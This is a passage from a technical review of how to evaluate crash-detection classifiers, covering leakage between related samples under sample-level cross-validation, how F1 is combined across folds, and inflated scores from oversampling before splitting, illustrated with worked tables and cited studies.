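In cross-validation the memoriser's predictions equal the labels, so the covariance between predictions and labels is π(1 − π) = 0.09. On new scenarios it is zero. The formula therefore corrects recall from 1 to 0.10 and the false positive rate from 0 to 0.10, matching the grouped split. The formula also shows that when crashes are rare, leakage distorts recall more than the false positive rate, here by a factor of nine.

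The formula requires the classifier to flag the same share of samples in cross-validation as in deployment, which the memoriser does. Yuval and Rosset guarantee this by assuming that each sample's features are independent of the other samples' features, but windows from the same scenario don't satisfy that assumption. Estimating w is also laborious, because the analyst has to fit a model with group effects, simulate new labels from it many times, and retrain the classifier on each simulated set. If the classifier is meant for new scenarios, a grouped split is simpler.

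### Partial memorisation

Real models fall somewhere between the memoriser and a classifier that ignores the source of a window altogether. Let q be the fraction of test windows whose scenario the model recognises. Suppose it labels those windows correctly and does no better on the rest than on new scenarios. A sample-level split then measures

$$TPR_{cv}=q+(1-q)\,TPR\qquad FPR_{cv}=(1-q)\,FPR$$

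The next table applies this to two classifiers. The first is the classifier from the previous section, which has a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05 on new scenarios. The second flags 10% of windows at random. The crash share is 10%.

| Test windows recognised (q) | F1 of the useful classifier | F1 of the random one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.55 |
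| 75% | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An F1 of 0.78 could come from a useful classifier that recognises a quarter of its test windows, or from a worthless one that recognises three quarters. The inflation remains when F1 is recalculated for a different crash share. At q = 50%, recalculating the useful classifier's F1 for a road where 0.1% of windows contain a crash gives 0.07, while the true value is 0.03.

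### When the inflation is large

Recognising a scenario helps a model only if the scenario predicts the label, as it always does in the invented dataset. If only half the windows in each crash scenario carried the crash label, a model that recognised every scenario and flagged every window in the crash scenarios would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. If each of the 100 scenarios contained two crash windows, recognising the scenario would not help the model identify them.

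Recordings with mixed labels are not safe, however, because a model can recognise a moment as well as a whole recording. The motorcycle rides contain both kinds of window, and successive windows overlap by half. Under a five-fold sample-level split, about 96% of such windows would have at least one of their two overlapping neighbours in training, usually with the same label. (Shevtekar and colleagues avoided this with their grouped split.)

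The optimism also depends on whether the features identify a sample's source. Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023) tested this with a simulation in *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*. They generated a numerical outcome from five features plus effects specific to each group, and compared sample-level with grouped five-fold cross-validation for linear models and random forests (models that combine many decision trees). When every feature varied freely within groups, the sample-level error was slightly lower than the grouped error with 10 groups and hardly differed from it with 50. When one feature had the same value throughout each group, the sample-level error was considerably lower in many settings. Crash data contain many such features, since weather, speed limit, road type and vehicle model rarely change within a scenario.

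A model has to be flexible to exploit these features. A random forest or a deep neural network can learn a separate prediction for each of 100 scenarios, which a linear model with a handful of coefficients can hardly do.

The number of groups matters because a model can more easily tell groups apart when there are few of them. Saeb and colleagues simulated between 4 and 32 people, half of them ill, with 100 records each, and trained random forests to recognise the illness. With few people, making individuals more different from one another did not raise the sample-level error but dramatically raised the error on people held out of training. The gap narrowed as the number of people grew and they became harder to tell apart, but the sample-level error was still too low. Hornung and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found more inflation than their own simulation because the labels in those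 studies never changed within a group, or because the studies had a few large groups. Crash datasets often have both properties, at least among the crash examples, where a few dozen events may supply thousands of windows.

### False precision

Related samples also make a score look more precise than it is, and a grouped split doesn't cure that. Score each crash window 1 if the classifier flags it and 0 if not, so that recall is the mean of these scores. Let each score have variance σ², and let any two scores from the same scenario have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum over a scenario's m windows consists of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

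$$m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2=m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

For independent windows, the variance would be mσ². The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect. Dividing the number of windows by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent windows that would estimate recall equally well. For the 200 crash windows in the invented dataset, with m = 20, the results are as follows.

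| ρ | Design effect | Effective number of crash windows | 95% margin on a recall of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | ±0.06 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 69 | ±0.09 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 19 | ±0.18 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | ±0.25 |

At ρ = 0.5, the 200 windows carry about as much information as 19 independent windows, and treating all 200 as independent gives a margin of error of 0.06 instead of 0.18. Cutting each scenario into 40 windows instead of 20, with the same ρ, raises the effective number only from 19.0 to 19.5, while doubling the number of crash scenarios would raise it to 38. The 27,000 or so collision windows in the motorcycle study come from 153 rides, so at ρ = 0.5 they would carry about as much information as 300 independent windows.

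The margin of error on the false positive rate grows by the same factor. For a rate of 0.05 measured on 1,800 non-crash windows from 90 scenarios, the margin grows from 0.01 to 0.03. The false positive rate largely determines F1 on the road, so this uncertainty matters. In mapping, observations can be related because they are close together. The documentation for BORG, software that checks data for such dependence, gives an example in which 1,000 observations on a dense grid may amount to only about 100 independent ones.

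Under a sample-level split, the spread of scores between folds does not reveal this optimism, because every fold contains windows from nearly every scenario and so the folds are alike. *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from satellite tracks of 43 elk in Alberta. A model of where elk choose to go looked outstanding under a sample-level split. Holding out whole animals lowered the average score and made it vary much more from fold to fold. Also keeping animals with overlapping ranges in the same fold did not lower the score further, so the individual animal was apparently the right level of grouping. An analyst can run the same check on driving data by grouping first by scenario, then by driver, then by place.

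### The dispute over grouped splits

Saeb and colleagues argue that the split should match how the model will be used. A model for diagnosing new patients should be tested on people it has not trained on, and a model that tracks a known patient should be tested on that patient's later records. On phone recordings of everyday activities, the error was 2% under a sample-level split and between 7% and 27% on new people. They also reviewed 62 studies that used phones or wearable sensors for clinical prediction, 28 of which had used sample-level splits. Among the studies with usable figures, the median error was 5.6% with sample-level splits and 13% with grouped splits. Sample-level splits are still used. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, a systematic review, lists two studies that pooled all participants' observations and split them at random.

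Roberts and colleagues recommend holding out whole groups, regions or periods, called a blocked split, wherever the data have such structure. They advise this even when the model's errors show no correlation, because a flexible model can fit the structure through an unrelated feature, which keeps it from showing in the errors. But they accept that a random split may be fair when the model will only make predictions for the groups it trained on.

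*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), an exchange between Saeb and colleagues and two reviewers of their paper, includes the opposing case. Max Little, one of the participants, objects that clustering doesn't imply dependence. If each record comes from a randomly chosen member of a fixed set of people, each with their own typical values, the records cluster by person but are still independent draws from one mixture of distributions, so a random split is valid. Holding out a person, he argues, makes the training and test distributions differ, and the model underfits because its training data lack part of the pattern. As evidence, Little cites clinical data in which successive records of the same person had an average correlation of only 0.06, although the values differed clearly between people.

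This objection holds if the next record comes from one of the same people, because Little's model then describes the situation and the random split is right. If the record comes from someone new, that person's distribution is missing from the training data, and only a grouped split reproduces this. The low correlation shows only that a person's records vary independently around that person's average. The ρ in the design effect measures how much of the total variation lies between groups, so it can be close to 1 even when successive records within each group are uncorrelated.

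The criticism that grouped cross-validation is pessimistic is partly right when there are few groups. Grouped five-fold cross-validation on 100 scenarios trains each model on 80, so the final model, trained on all 100, should do slightly better than the cross-validation score. With only a few groups, holding some out can hurt performance severely. In the activity recordings, the error on new people was 27% with two people in the dataset and 9% with 30. But in their simulation, Saeb and colleagues measured the true error by testing the trained models on ten newly simulated people. The grouped estimate was close to the true error, and the sample-level estimate was far too low.

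Little also warns that a grouped split can't detect every shortcut. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, a model that only detects age will still score well. Likewise, if all the crash recordings come from one type of dashcam, a model that detects the dashcam will do well on new scenarios from the same dataset. Little suggests running both kinds of split and treating an unexpected gap as a sign that the model may be identifying sources. This is easy to do and useful whichever score the analyst reports.

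In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) criticize blocked splits on different grounds. They took an existing map of forest biomass in the Amazon as the truth, sampled 500 grid cells, trained a random forest to predict the rest, and compared the estimated error with the real error over the whole map. They did this 500 times for each of three sampling patterns. When the sampled cells covered the area evenly or at random, ordinary cross-validation was nearly unbiased, while spatial methods, which separated test cells from training cells by up to 350 km, overestimated the error. When the samples were clustered, ordinary cross-validation was too optimistic, and the spatial methods still overestimated the error. Wadoux and colleagues conclude that the only sound way to evaluate a map is to test it on a new random sample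 of the area.

Their result arises because most predictions for a map made from evenly spread samples are near a sampled point, so testing hundreds of kilometres from the training samples is harder than the actual task. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, repeated the simulation and added moderately clustered samples and predictions for an entirely new region. They recommend choosing folds so that the distances between test and training points match those between the places to predict and the training points. This gave reliable estimates in every case except the new region, where all the forms of cross-validation they tried were too optimistic because cross-validation can't reproduce conditions that are absent from the dataset.

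For crash classifiers, Wadoux and colleagues' argument applies to a model that fills in crash risk along a road network from sensors spread evenly over it. Little's argument applies to filling in missing labels, provided that reviewers labelled a random part of each driver's recordings. A fleet that trains a model on its drivers' past recordings and uses it to monitor the same drivers next month should split the data by time, since a random split would let the model train on recordings made after those it is tested on. Saeb and colleagues' grouped splits suit the most common case, a detector for future crashes, usually with new drivers.

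Simulated scenarios can call for both grouped and random splitting. For example, a developer might vary the gap in a cut-in manoeuvre from 5 to 30 metres and expect the same range on the road. All windows from one simulation run belong in the same fold, because no future event will continue that run. But the runs can go into folds at random, since a real cut-in at 12 metres will have simulated neighbours at 11 and 13. Holding out every gap below 10 metres would test extrapolation, and would be too pessimistic unless the detector will meet gaps outside the simulated range.

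### Leakage and the ranking of models

A sample-level split can also rank models in the wrong order, because it inflates some scores more than others. The memoriser has an F1 of 1.0 under a sample-level split and 0.10 under a grouped split, while the useful classifier has 0.71 under both if it recognises no scenarios. Less extreme models can change places too. Suppose a flexible model has a recall of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.08 on new scenarios, for an F1 of 0.52. If it recognises half the test windows, its sample-level F1 is 0.74, which is higher than the useful classifier's 0.71.

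Cross-validation can rank two classifiers in the wrong order even when both recognise the same share of test windows. A cautious classifier with a recall of 0.50 and no false alarms has an F1 of 0.67 on new scenarios, below the useful classifier's 0.71. If both recognise half the test windows, the cautious classifier scores 0.86 and the useful one 0.85, because the cautious one has more missed crashes for leakage to correct.

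Roberts and colleagues tested how related samples affect model choice by simulating 50 species whose body mass depended on latitude, with related species resembling one another. They gave each selection method eight equations of increasing complexity, one of which had the correct form. The worst methods, including random cross-validation, chose the correct form in only 12% to 18% of 100 simulations and more often chose one that was too complex. Holding out related species together worked clearly better. The percentages come from a single small simulation with regression equations and don't transfer to crash classifiers, but a bias towards complex models is what one would expect when extra flexibility helps a model to memorise.

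Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019) found in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* that correcting the bias substantially improved both the error estimate and the choice of model, in simulations and in real data. Hornung and colleagues cite Bernau and colleagues (2014), who found that the ranking of learning methods could change between tests on the same groups and tests on new ones.

Cross-validation is still likely to rank models correctly when the inflation is slight, or when the models are similarly flexible, use the same features and differ widely in quality. Developers mostly compare models in less favourable conditions, such as a deep network against a simple rule, or one set of features against a larger one. They also use cross-validation to choose settings such as the depth of a decision tree or the length of training. With a sample-level split, these choices favour memorisation, so developers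 deploy a worse model and report too high a score.

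## Simulations of how F1 is combined across folds

Cross-validation produces a separate set of error counts for each fold, even when no group appears in both training and test data. Researchers can combine these counts into one F1 in several ways, which can give very different results. In *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, Forman and Scholz (2010) informally surveyed dozens of articles and found that researchers used incompatible methods, mostly without specifying which. They then ran a simulation to test which method comes closest to the true F1.

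### Three definitions of cross-validated F1

Forman and Scholz found three formulas in use. Two are the fold-averaged F1 and the pooled F1. The third takes the mean precision and the mean recall over the folds, written with a bar, and combines them:

$$F_1\text{ from averaged precision and recall}=\frac{2\,\bar P\,\bar R}{\bar P+\bar R}$$

To show how much these can differ, they trained a text classifier on 1,504 samples from a Reuters news collection, 15 of them positive, and split the data into four stratified folds. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

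| Fold | Positives | TP | FP | Precision | Recall | F1 | Weight in pooled F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6/48 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 100% | 89% | 9/48 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 24% | 100% | 38% | 21/48 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 38% | 75% | 50% | 12/48 |

For the same predictions, F1 is 69% when averaged across folds, 73% when calculated from average precision and recall, and 58% when calculated from the pooled folds.

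Pooled F1 is a weighted average of the fold scores. Prati (2026) proves a general version of this in *A Unified Algebraic Framework for Classification Performance Evaluation*, in which each part's weight is the denominator of its score. Fold 3 has 4 positives and 17 flagged samples, so its F1 has a denominator of 21. This gives the fold 21/48 of the weight instead of a quarter, and its poor score pulls pooled F1 down. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that the weighted and unweighted averages are guaranteed to agree only if all the denominators are equal. Stratifying doesn't ensure this, because it equalises the number of positives in each fold but not the number of flagged samples.

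F1 computed from averaged precision and recall is never lower than the average of the per-fold F1 scores. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) proves this for averages over classes, and the same algebra works for folds. The gap can approach 0.5. Suppose a detector flags only one of hundreds of crashes in half the folds, with no false alarms, and flags everything in the other half, where crashes are very rare. Its F1 is close to zero in every fold, but its average precision and average recall are both about 0.5, and so is the F1 computed from them. Opitz and Burst also give examples in which the two formulas rank classifiers differently.

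Software defaults often determine how F1 is combined across folds. In version 3.6.1 of WEKA, a machine learning toolkit, one interface pooled the counts by default and another averaged the fold scores. The documentation for the R package mlr3 lists averaging as the default and pooling as an option.

### Folds in which the classifier flags nothing

If a classifier flags nothing in a fold, its precision there is 0/0. The count formula for F1 gives zero if the fold contains a crash, and many programs use that value. Other programs skip the fold, sometimes only because the division by zero raised an error.

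Forman and Scholz give a second example with four folds of four positives each. The classifier raised no false alarms and found 2, 0, 4 and 4 of the positives, so the fold scores are 67%, 0%, 100% and 100%. The fold-averaged F1 is 67% with the zero included and 89% if that fold is skipped, which leaves out its four missed positives. Pooled F1 is 77% and needs no special rule for that fold, because its four misses are counted in the total.

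The two rules also favour different classifiers. Scoring such folds as zero penalises classifiers that rarely predict a crash, and Forman and Scholz suspect that this has led researchers to prefer methods that raise more false alarms. Skipping such folds rewards a classifier for predicting no crashes in folds where it would have scored badly.

F1 is also undefined in a fold with no crashes if the classifier correctly flags nothing, because even the count formula gives 0/0. The software package *aggmetrics* (Prati, 2026) offers four conventions for this case: leave the fold out, score it 0, score it 1, or return "not a number". An analyst with four folds at 0.70 and one such fold could therefore report a mean F1 of 0.70, 0.56 or 0.76 under the first three.

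### The simulation

To measure the bias of each method, Forman and Scholz simulated a classifier with a known true F1 instead of training one. They set its precision and recall to the same value, 80% in the main experiment, and simulated ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 cases. In each fold of 100, they drew the numbers of detected positives and false alarms from binomial distributions. They repeated this a million times, with positives making up between 1% and 25% of the cases.

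Pooled F1 was almost unbiased throughout, and the other methods were clearly biased when positives were rare. With 1% positives and stratified folds, each fold contains exactly one positive, and the expected scores follow directly from the binomial distributions:

| Method | Silent folds score zero | Silent folds skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Fold-averaged F1 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| F1 from averaged precision and recall | 0.76 | 0.91 |
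| Pooled F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The classifier predicts no positives in about 16% of these folds, so the rule for scoring such folds matters a lot. At 5% positives, such folds are rare and the two columns are nearly equal. Forman and Scholz found that F1 computed from averaged precision and recall was still more than 1% too high at 5% positives, and fold-averaged F1 was slightly too low. These biases grew as the classifier got worse. Pooled F1 also varied least between repetitions at 5% positives and above, but not always at 1%.

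They explain the downward bias of fold-averaged F1 by the curvature of the formula. In a fold with four crashes and no false alarms, F1 rises from 0 to 0.40, 0.67, 0.86 and 1 as the number of detected crashes goes from zero to four, so each further detection adds less than the one before. A classifier that finds three crashes in every fold averages 0.86, while one that alternates between two and four averages 0.83, although both find three quarters of the crashes. Detection counts in small folds vary a lot by chance, and the bad draws lower the average F1 more than the good ones raise it. Pooling adds up the counts before computing F1, and the totals stay in a range where the curve is nearly straight. The remaining downward bias is about a hundredth as large.

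False alarms have the opposite effect, because each additional one lowers F1 by less than the one before. This is why fold-averaged F1 was higher than pooled F1 in the Reuters example, where 13 of the 19 false alarms fell in one fold. If they had been spread evenly, both methods would have given 58%. So the fold average isn't always too low, and it may well be too high for a crash detector whose false alarms come mostly from a few rough roads.

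### What clustered crashes add

The simulation drew every outcome independently, with the same recall and false positive rate in every fold. Driving data don't meet these assumptions. The differences mostly strengthen the case against averaging F1 across folds, but they also limit how much pooling can help.

Grouped folds may contain very different numbers of crashes. Suppose that, by bad luck, the five folds of the invented dataset (100 scenarios, ten of them crashes) contain 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 crashes. The classifier has a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05 in every fold where these can be measured.

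| Crash scenarios in fold | TP | FN | FP | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 19 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 32 | 8 | 18 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 48 | 12 | 17 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 64 | 16 | 16 | 0.80 |

The fold-averaged F1 is 0.57, or 0.72 without the crash-free fold, and the pooled F1 is 0.71. The classifier is equally good in every fold, and the fold scores differ only because the share of crashes differs. The crash-free fold scores zero whether it contains one false alarm or 200, and skipping it leaves out 20 false alarms that should be counted.

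The same thing happens in practice with medical images. *Domain-Adaptive Transfer Learning for HPV Lesion Classification in Whole Slide Images* reports an F1 that varied by ±0.161 between folds grouped by patient, and attributes nearly all of this variation to one patient with only 1.0% positive image patches. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (2012) describes the underlying conflict in protein data, where amino acids from one protein have to stay in the same fold, which prevents full stratification. Simply averaging the areas under the folds' precision-recall curves can then be too optimistic.

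Crash-free folds are also far more likely when the crash windows come from a few scenarios, each kept in one fold, than when they are independent. If 50 independent crash samples go into ten folds at random, the chance that at least one fold gets none is about 5%. If 50 crash windows come from five such scenarios, at least five of the ten folds get none.

If the classifier also flags either all the windows of a scenario or none of them (ρ = 1), the 200 crash windows in the invented dataset count as only ten positives. Ten was the smallest number in the simulation, and Forman and Scholz remark that most researchers would avoid drawing conclusions from so few. With one crash scenario in each of ten folds, the expected fold-averaged F1 is 0.69 if silent folds score zero and 0.79 if the analyst skips them, compared with a true value of 0.71. Pooled F1 is still nearly unbiased, but the design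 effect raises its standard deviation from about 0.02 to 0.10, so chance can easily shift the score more than the choice of formula does.

### Arguments against pooling

Two developers of scikit-learn disagree with the recommendation to pool. On the project's mailing list, Varoquaux (2019), in *Why is cross_val_predict discouraged?*, argued that cross-validation estimates a double expectation, over training sets and over test data, so the correct procedure is to average within each fold and then across folds. Varoquaux added that other procedures estimate different quantities that are harder to study. In the same thread, Nothman (2019) wanted to know whether performance varies strongly with the training set, which a pooled score does not show. The documentation of scikit-learn's *sklearn.model_selection.cross_val_predict*, a function that collects the predictions from all folds, also warns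 that scoring them together may not be a valid way to measure generalisation.

Varoquaux's argument works for accuracy, which is an average over samples, but not for F1, which has no per-sample values to average within a fold. Fold-averaged F1 estimates the expected F1 on a test set the size of one fold, so the quantity it estimates changes when the analyst goes from five folds to ten. An operator who will run a detector for months has little use for this quantity. Nothman's objection is stronger, because one of the k models may have failed badly and pooled F1 alone won't reveal it. Publishing each fold's error counts solves this, since readers can then compute either score. *MarkerScout* (2026), a study of disease markers, partly solves the problem by giving the mean and standard deviation of the fold scores along with the total counts.

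Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, are more neutral. They see no consensus on whether averaging or pooling is better, and note that both are biased for ratios such as precision, whose numerator and denominator vary together. In their example, five folds with about 100 positives and 200 negatives each give 0.7443 by averaging and 0.7427 by pooling. This is consistent with the simulation, where the differences shrank as positives became more common. The choice therefore hardly matters for a large, evenly divided dataset, and the recommendation to pool is important mainly for the small or uneven folds that grouped crash data tend to produce.

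Another argument for averaging is that pooling lets large folds dominate. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example with folds of 10 and 90 cases, where fold-averaged F1 is 73.3% and pooled F1 is 79.6%. It interprets the pooled score as describing performance on a random observation and the average as describing performance on a random fold or group, which may be preferable if groups deserve equal weight. This is a good reason to worry about long recordings, which supply more windows than short ones. But a fold usually mixes many scenarios, so weighting folds equally doesn't weight scenarios equally. Pooling event-level counts comes closer to doing so.

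Practice remains divided, but some recent studies pool predictions across folds. *Data-Driven Prediction and Uncertainty Quantification of PWR Crud-Induced Power Shift* (2024), on nuclear reactors, does so explicitly because averaging can be biased when positives are rare. *Hybrid quantum learning for imbalanced blood-cell classification* (2026) pools the predictions for all 821 images and repeats the procedure with three random seeds to show how much the results vary.

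Pooling counts across folds is safe, but pooling raw scores is not. In another Reuters task, Forman and Scholz found ROC areas of 96%, 91%, 94% and 87% in four folds, an average of 92%. Merging all the scores into one ranking lowered the area to 80%, because a score of 0.3 from one model didn't mean the same as 0.3 from another. They therefore recommend averaging the ROC area. For F1, it follows that the analyst needs to choose each model's threshold from its own training data before adding up the errors. Averaging ROC areas also has a weakness when folds are grouped and uneven. *Validating the validation* describes a drug-screening dataset whose three folds scored 0.69, 0.00 and 0.56, and argues that the mean discards the uncertainty of each fold.

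### Pooling and leakage

No way of combining the folds can remove leakage, because the leaked information has already changed the counts. On the invented dataset, the memorising model makes no errors under a sample-level split, so all three formulas give it an F1 of 1.0. Forman and Scholz say that familiar mistakes, such as having near-duplicate cases in the training and test data, are more often a problem than the subtleties of computing F1.

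Varanka, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage and Evaluation Issues in Micro-Expression Analysis*, examined leakage and the averaging of F1 in the recognition of facial expressions that last at most half a second. The benchmark has 442 clips of 68 people, and each fold holds out one person. Averaging F1 over these folds gave a markedly lower score than calculating it once from the pooled predictions. The true value was unknown, so this confirms that the gap is large on grouped data but doesn't show which score is right. With an average of six or seven clips per person, many folds probably lacked at least one of the expressions. Leakage was the more common fault, and it raised scores. One model had an F1 of 77.2% when its developers used the test fold to decide when to stop training, but 49.6% when Varanka and colleagues fixed the length of training in advance.

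## Experiments with oversampling before the data are split

Analysts can also cause leakage by adding artificial crash samples before they divide the data into folds. They add these samples because a model trained on very few crashes tends to miss crashes.

### Random oversampling and SMOTE

In random oversampling, the analyst picks crash samples at random, with replacement, and adds copies of them to the dataset until the classes are the same size. The invented dataset has 200 crash windows and 1,800 others, so balancing it takes 1,600 copies. Each crash window then appears nine times on average.

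SMOTE, short for synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates new samples instead of copies. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, tested it on mammography data with 260 positives and 10,923 negatives. At high rates of oversampling, decision trees trained on copies grew much larger than trees trained on SMOTE samples and recognised fewer positives. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, set out the rule, which for crashes works as follows:

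1. Take a crash sample, $x_i$.
2. Find its five nearest neighbours among the other crash samples.
3. Pick one of these neighbours at random, $x_j$.
4. Draw a random number λ between 0 and 1 and compute $x_{new}=x_i+\lambda(x_j-x_i)$.
5. Label the new sample a crash, and repeat until there are enough.

If one crash has a speed of 50 km/h and a deceleration of 6 m/s², and its neighbour has 60 km/h and 8 m/s², then λ = 0.3 gives a new sample with 53 km/h and 6.6 m/s². New samples lie on the line between the two real crashes, and their average distance from the nearer crash is a quarter of the distance between the two.

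### Leaked copies and a changed crash share

If the analyst oversamples first and splits afterwards, copies of one crash end up in both training and test folds. With r copies of each crash, counting the original, and five folds, the chance that a test copy has at least one twin in training is about

$$1-\left(\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^{r-1}$$

*Joint use of over- and under-sampling techniques and cross-validation* (Blagus and Lusa, 2015) derives a more exact version. If a third of the original samples are crashes, each crash must appear twice to balance the classes, and 80% of the crash copies in the test set have an identical copy in the training set. If 10% are crashes, each must appear nine times, and practically every crash copy in the test set has an identical copy in the training set. This overlap occurs even if the original samples are all independent.

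SMOTE causes similar leakage. A synthetic training sample can lie close to a real crash in the test fold, and a synthetic test sample can lie between two real crashes that the model trained on.

Oversampling before the split also raises the share of crashes in the test folds, from 10% to 50% in the invented dataset. This increase alone raises the useful classifier's F1 from 0.71 to 0.86. Recalculating F1 for the original share removes this effect but not that of the leak. ROC area doesn't depend on the share of crashes, so any rise in it comes from the leak.

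### A simulation with nothing to learn

Blagus and Lusa generated 1,000 samples, 10% of them positive, with ten features of pure random noise. No classifier can do better than guessing on such data, so the true ROC area is 0.50. They trained decision trees with two-fold cross-validation, resampling either the whole dataset before the split or only the training fold, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. In their version of SMOTE they also discarded negatives, which is why the share of positives varies in the table. (The shares follow from their description of each method.)

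| Method | Positive share of test folds if resampled before the split | F1, resampled before the split | F1, resampled in training folds only | ROC area, resampled before the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding negatives | 50% | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Copying positives | 50% | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| SMOTE, one new sample per positive | 67% | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| SMOTE, five new samples per positive | 55% | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.71 |

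When Blagus and Lusa resampled only the training folds, the ROC area was 0.50 for every method.

Discarding negatives creates no copies, so nothing leaks and the ROC area stays at 0.50. F1 still triples, but only because the test folds contain more positives. The two SMOTE rows have the same F1, although their ROC areas show that the leak was much larger with five new samples per positive. With one new sample per positive, F1 is high mostly because 67% of the samples are positive, and flagging every sample would then give an F1 of 0.80.

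For oversampling by copying, the reported recall and false positive rate are enough to separate the effect of the leak from that of the changed class balance. With correct resampling, recall and the false positive rate were both 0.23, and F1 was 0.14 at the original positive share of 10%. At a share of 50%, the same rates would give an F1 of 0.31, so the leak accounts for the rest of the rise to 0.78. With the leaked rates, F1 at the original 10% would be 0.36, still more than twice the correct value. The leak raised F1 only by raising recall, to 0.84. The false positive rate worsened to 0.32 because the negatives had no copies in the training data.

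The leak was larger in small datasets. With 100 samples instead of 1,000, copying raised the ROC area by 0.40, and SMOTE raised it by 0.11 to 0.29, depending on the number of new samples.

Blagus and Lusa then repeated the comparison on 16 real datasets, ten from a public repository and six of gene activity in breast tumours. In one of the tumour datasets, applying SMOTE before the split gave a ROC area of 0.91 for predicting relapse, compared with 0.54 when they applied it correctly. The inflation was very small in two datasets with more than 4,000 samples, and in one where the classes were easy to tell apart.

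On a set of hepatitis patients, oversampling before the split also led to the wrong choice of method. Oversampling looked like the best remedy for imbalance, but correct cross-validation showed that it was the worst and that discarding negatives worked much better. Discarding negatives before the split can cause problems too. Blagus and Lusa criticise a study whose developers grouped the negatives into clusters and kept only one cluster at a time before cross-validating. The remaining negatives resembled each other, which made them easier to classify, even in the test folds.

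### Comparisons on more datasets

Demircioğlu (2024), in *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, measured the same error in radiomics, where researchers predict diagnoses from numerical features of medical scans. The study used 15 public datasets with 51 to 922 samples each, seven resampling methods, and five-fold cross-validation repeated 30 times. Oversampling before the split raised the ROC area by up to 0.34 and recall by up to 0.33. Undersampling before the split changed the ROC area by at most 0.04.

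The larger class in these datasets had at most four samples for each sample of the smaller class. Each one-unit increase in this ratio raised the ROC area by roughly 0.10, until the area approached 1. If 10% of samples are crashes, the ratio is nine, well outside the range Demircioğlu tested on real data. In a simulation with random labels, however, the leak alone produced ROC areas of up to 0.90.

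Demircioğlu also discusses a published model that predicts lung metastases in thyroid cancer patients. Of the 9,738 patients, 212 had lung metastases. The model's developers resampled the data before training and reported a ROC area of 0.99 with oversampling and 0.85 with undersampling. Demircioğlu attributes the difference to leakage. This is plausible, but we can't tell how much of the difference is due to leakage without a correct rerun.

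Estimates of how often researchers make this mistake vary. Demircioğlu found strong signs of it in five of 34 radiomics papers from 2023. Intharah and colleagues randomly sampled 300 applications of SMOTE from many fields and estimated that 37% resample the whole dataset before splitting it.

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, compared this error with other kinds of leakage on 2,047 public two-class datasets. Roth ran five-fold cross-validation on each dataset once correctly and once with a deliberate mistake, and recorded the difference in ROC area. The table gives the average rise. Its last three rows come from 206 imbalanced datasets, which Roth cut down to different sizes.

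| Mistake | Rise in ROC area |
|---|---|
| Scaling the features with the test data included | 0.000 |
| Removing outliers with the test data included | 0.000 |
| Compressing the features (principal component analysis) with the test data included | 0.001 |
| Using the test data to decide when to stop training | 0.008 |
| Replacing each category by its average label, with the test data included | 0.021 |
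| Picking the best of ten model configurations on the test data | 0.040 |
| Oversampling before the split, 2,000 samples | 0.069 |
| Oversampling before the split, 500 samples | 0.109 |
| Oversampling before the split, 50 samples | 0.247 |

Scaling the features with the test samples included hardly changed the score, although it is the textbook example of leakage. Those samples barely change a feature's mean and spread, which are calculated without labels. Replacing each category with its average label used the test labels and raised the score noticeably.

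On 777 imbalanced datasets, SMOTE inflated scores about as much as plain copying did, by an average of 0.55 standard deviations compared with 0.56. In the simulation by Blagus and Lusa, SMOTE caused less leakage than copying, possibly because they created fewer artificial samples with it.

Roth describes the oversampling experiment inconsistently. The introduction implies that only the training set contained artificial samples, while the results section places the oversampling before the split. The results fit the second description, since oversampling only the training data could hardly raise the area under the ROC curve by 0.247.

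Duplicates inflated the measured performance of flexible models most. When Roth copied test samples into the training data at a rate of 10%, the inflation was 0.37 standard deviations for naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic model, and 1.11 for an unrestricted decision tree.

These results don't show how the effect of oversampling compares with that of leakage between related samples. Roth's main experiments treat the rows of each dataset as independent. Roth compared random and grouped splits on only one dataset, of clicks on advertisements, and found a difference of 0.01. Roth expects larger effects in data with repeated records of the same patients or customers.

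### Two crash studies

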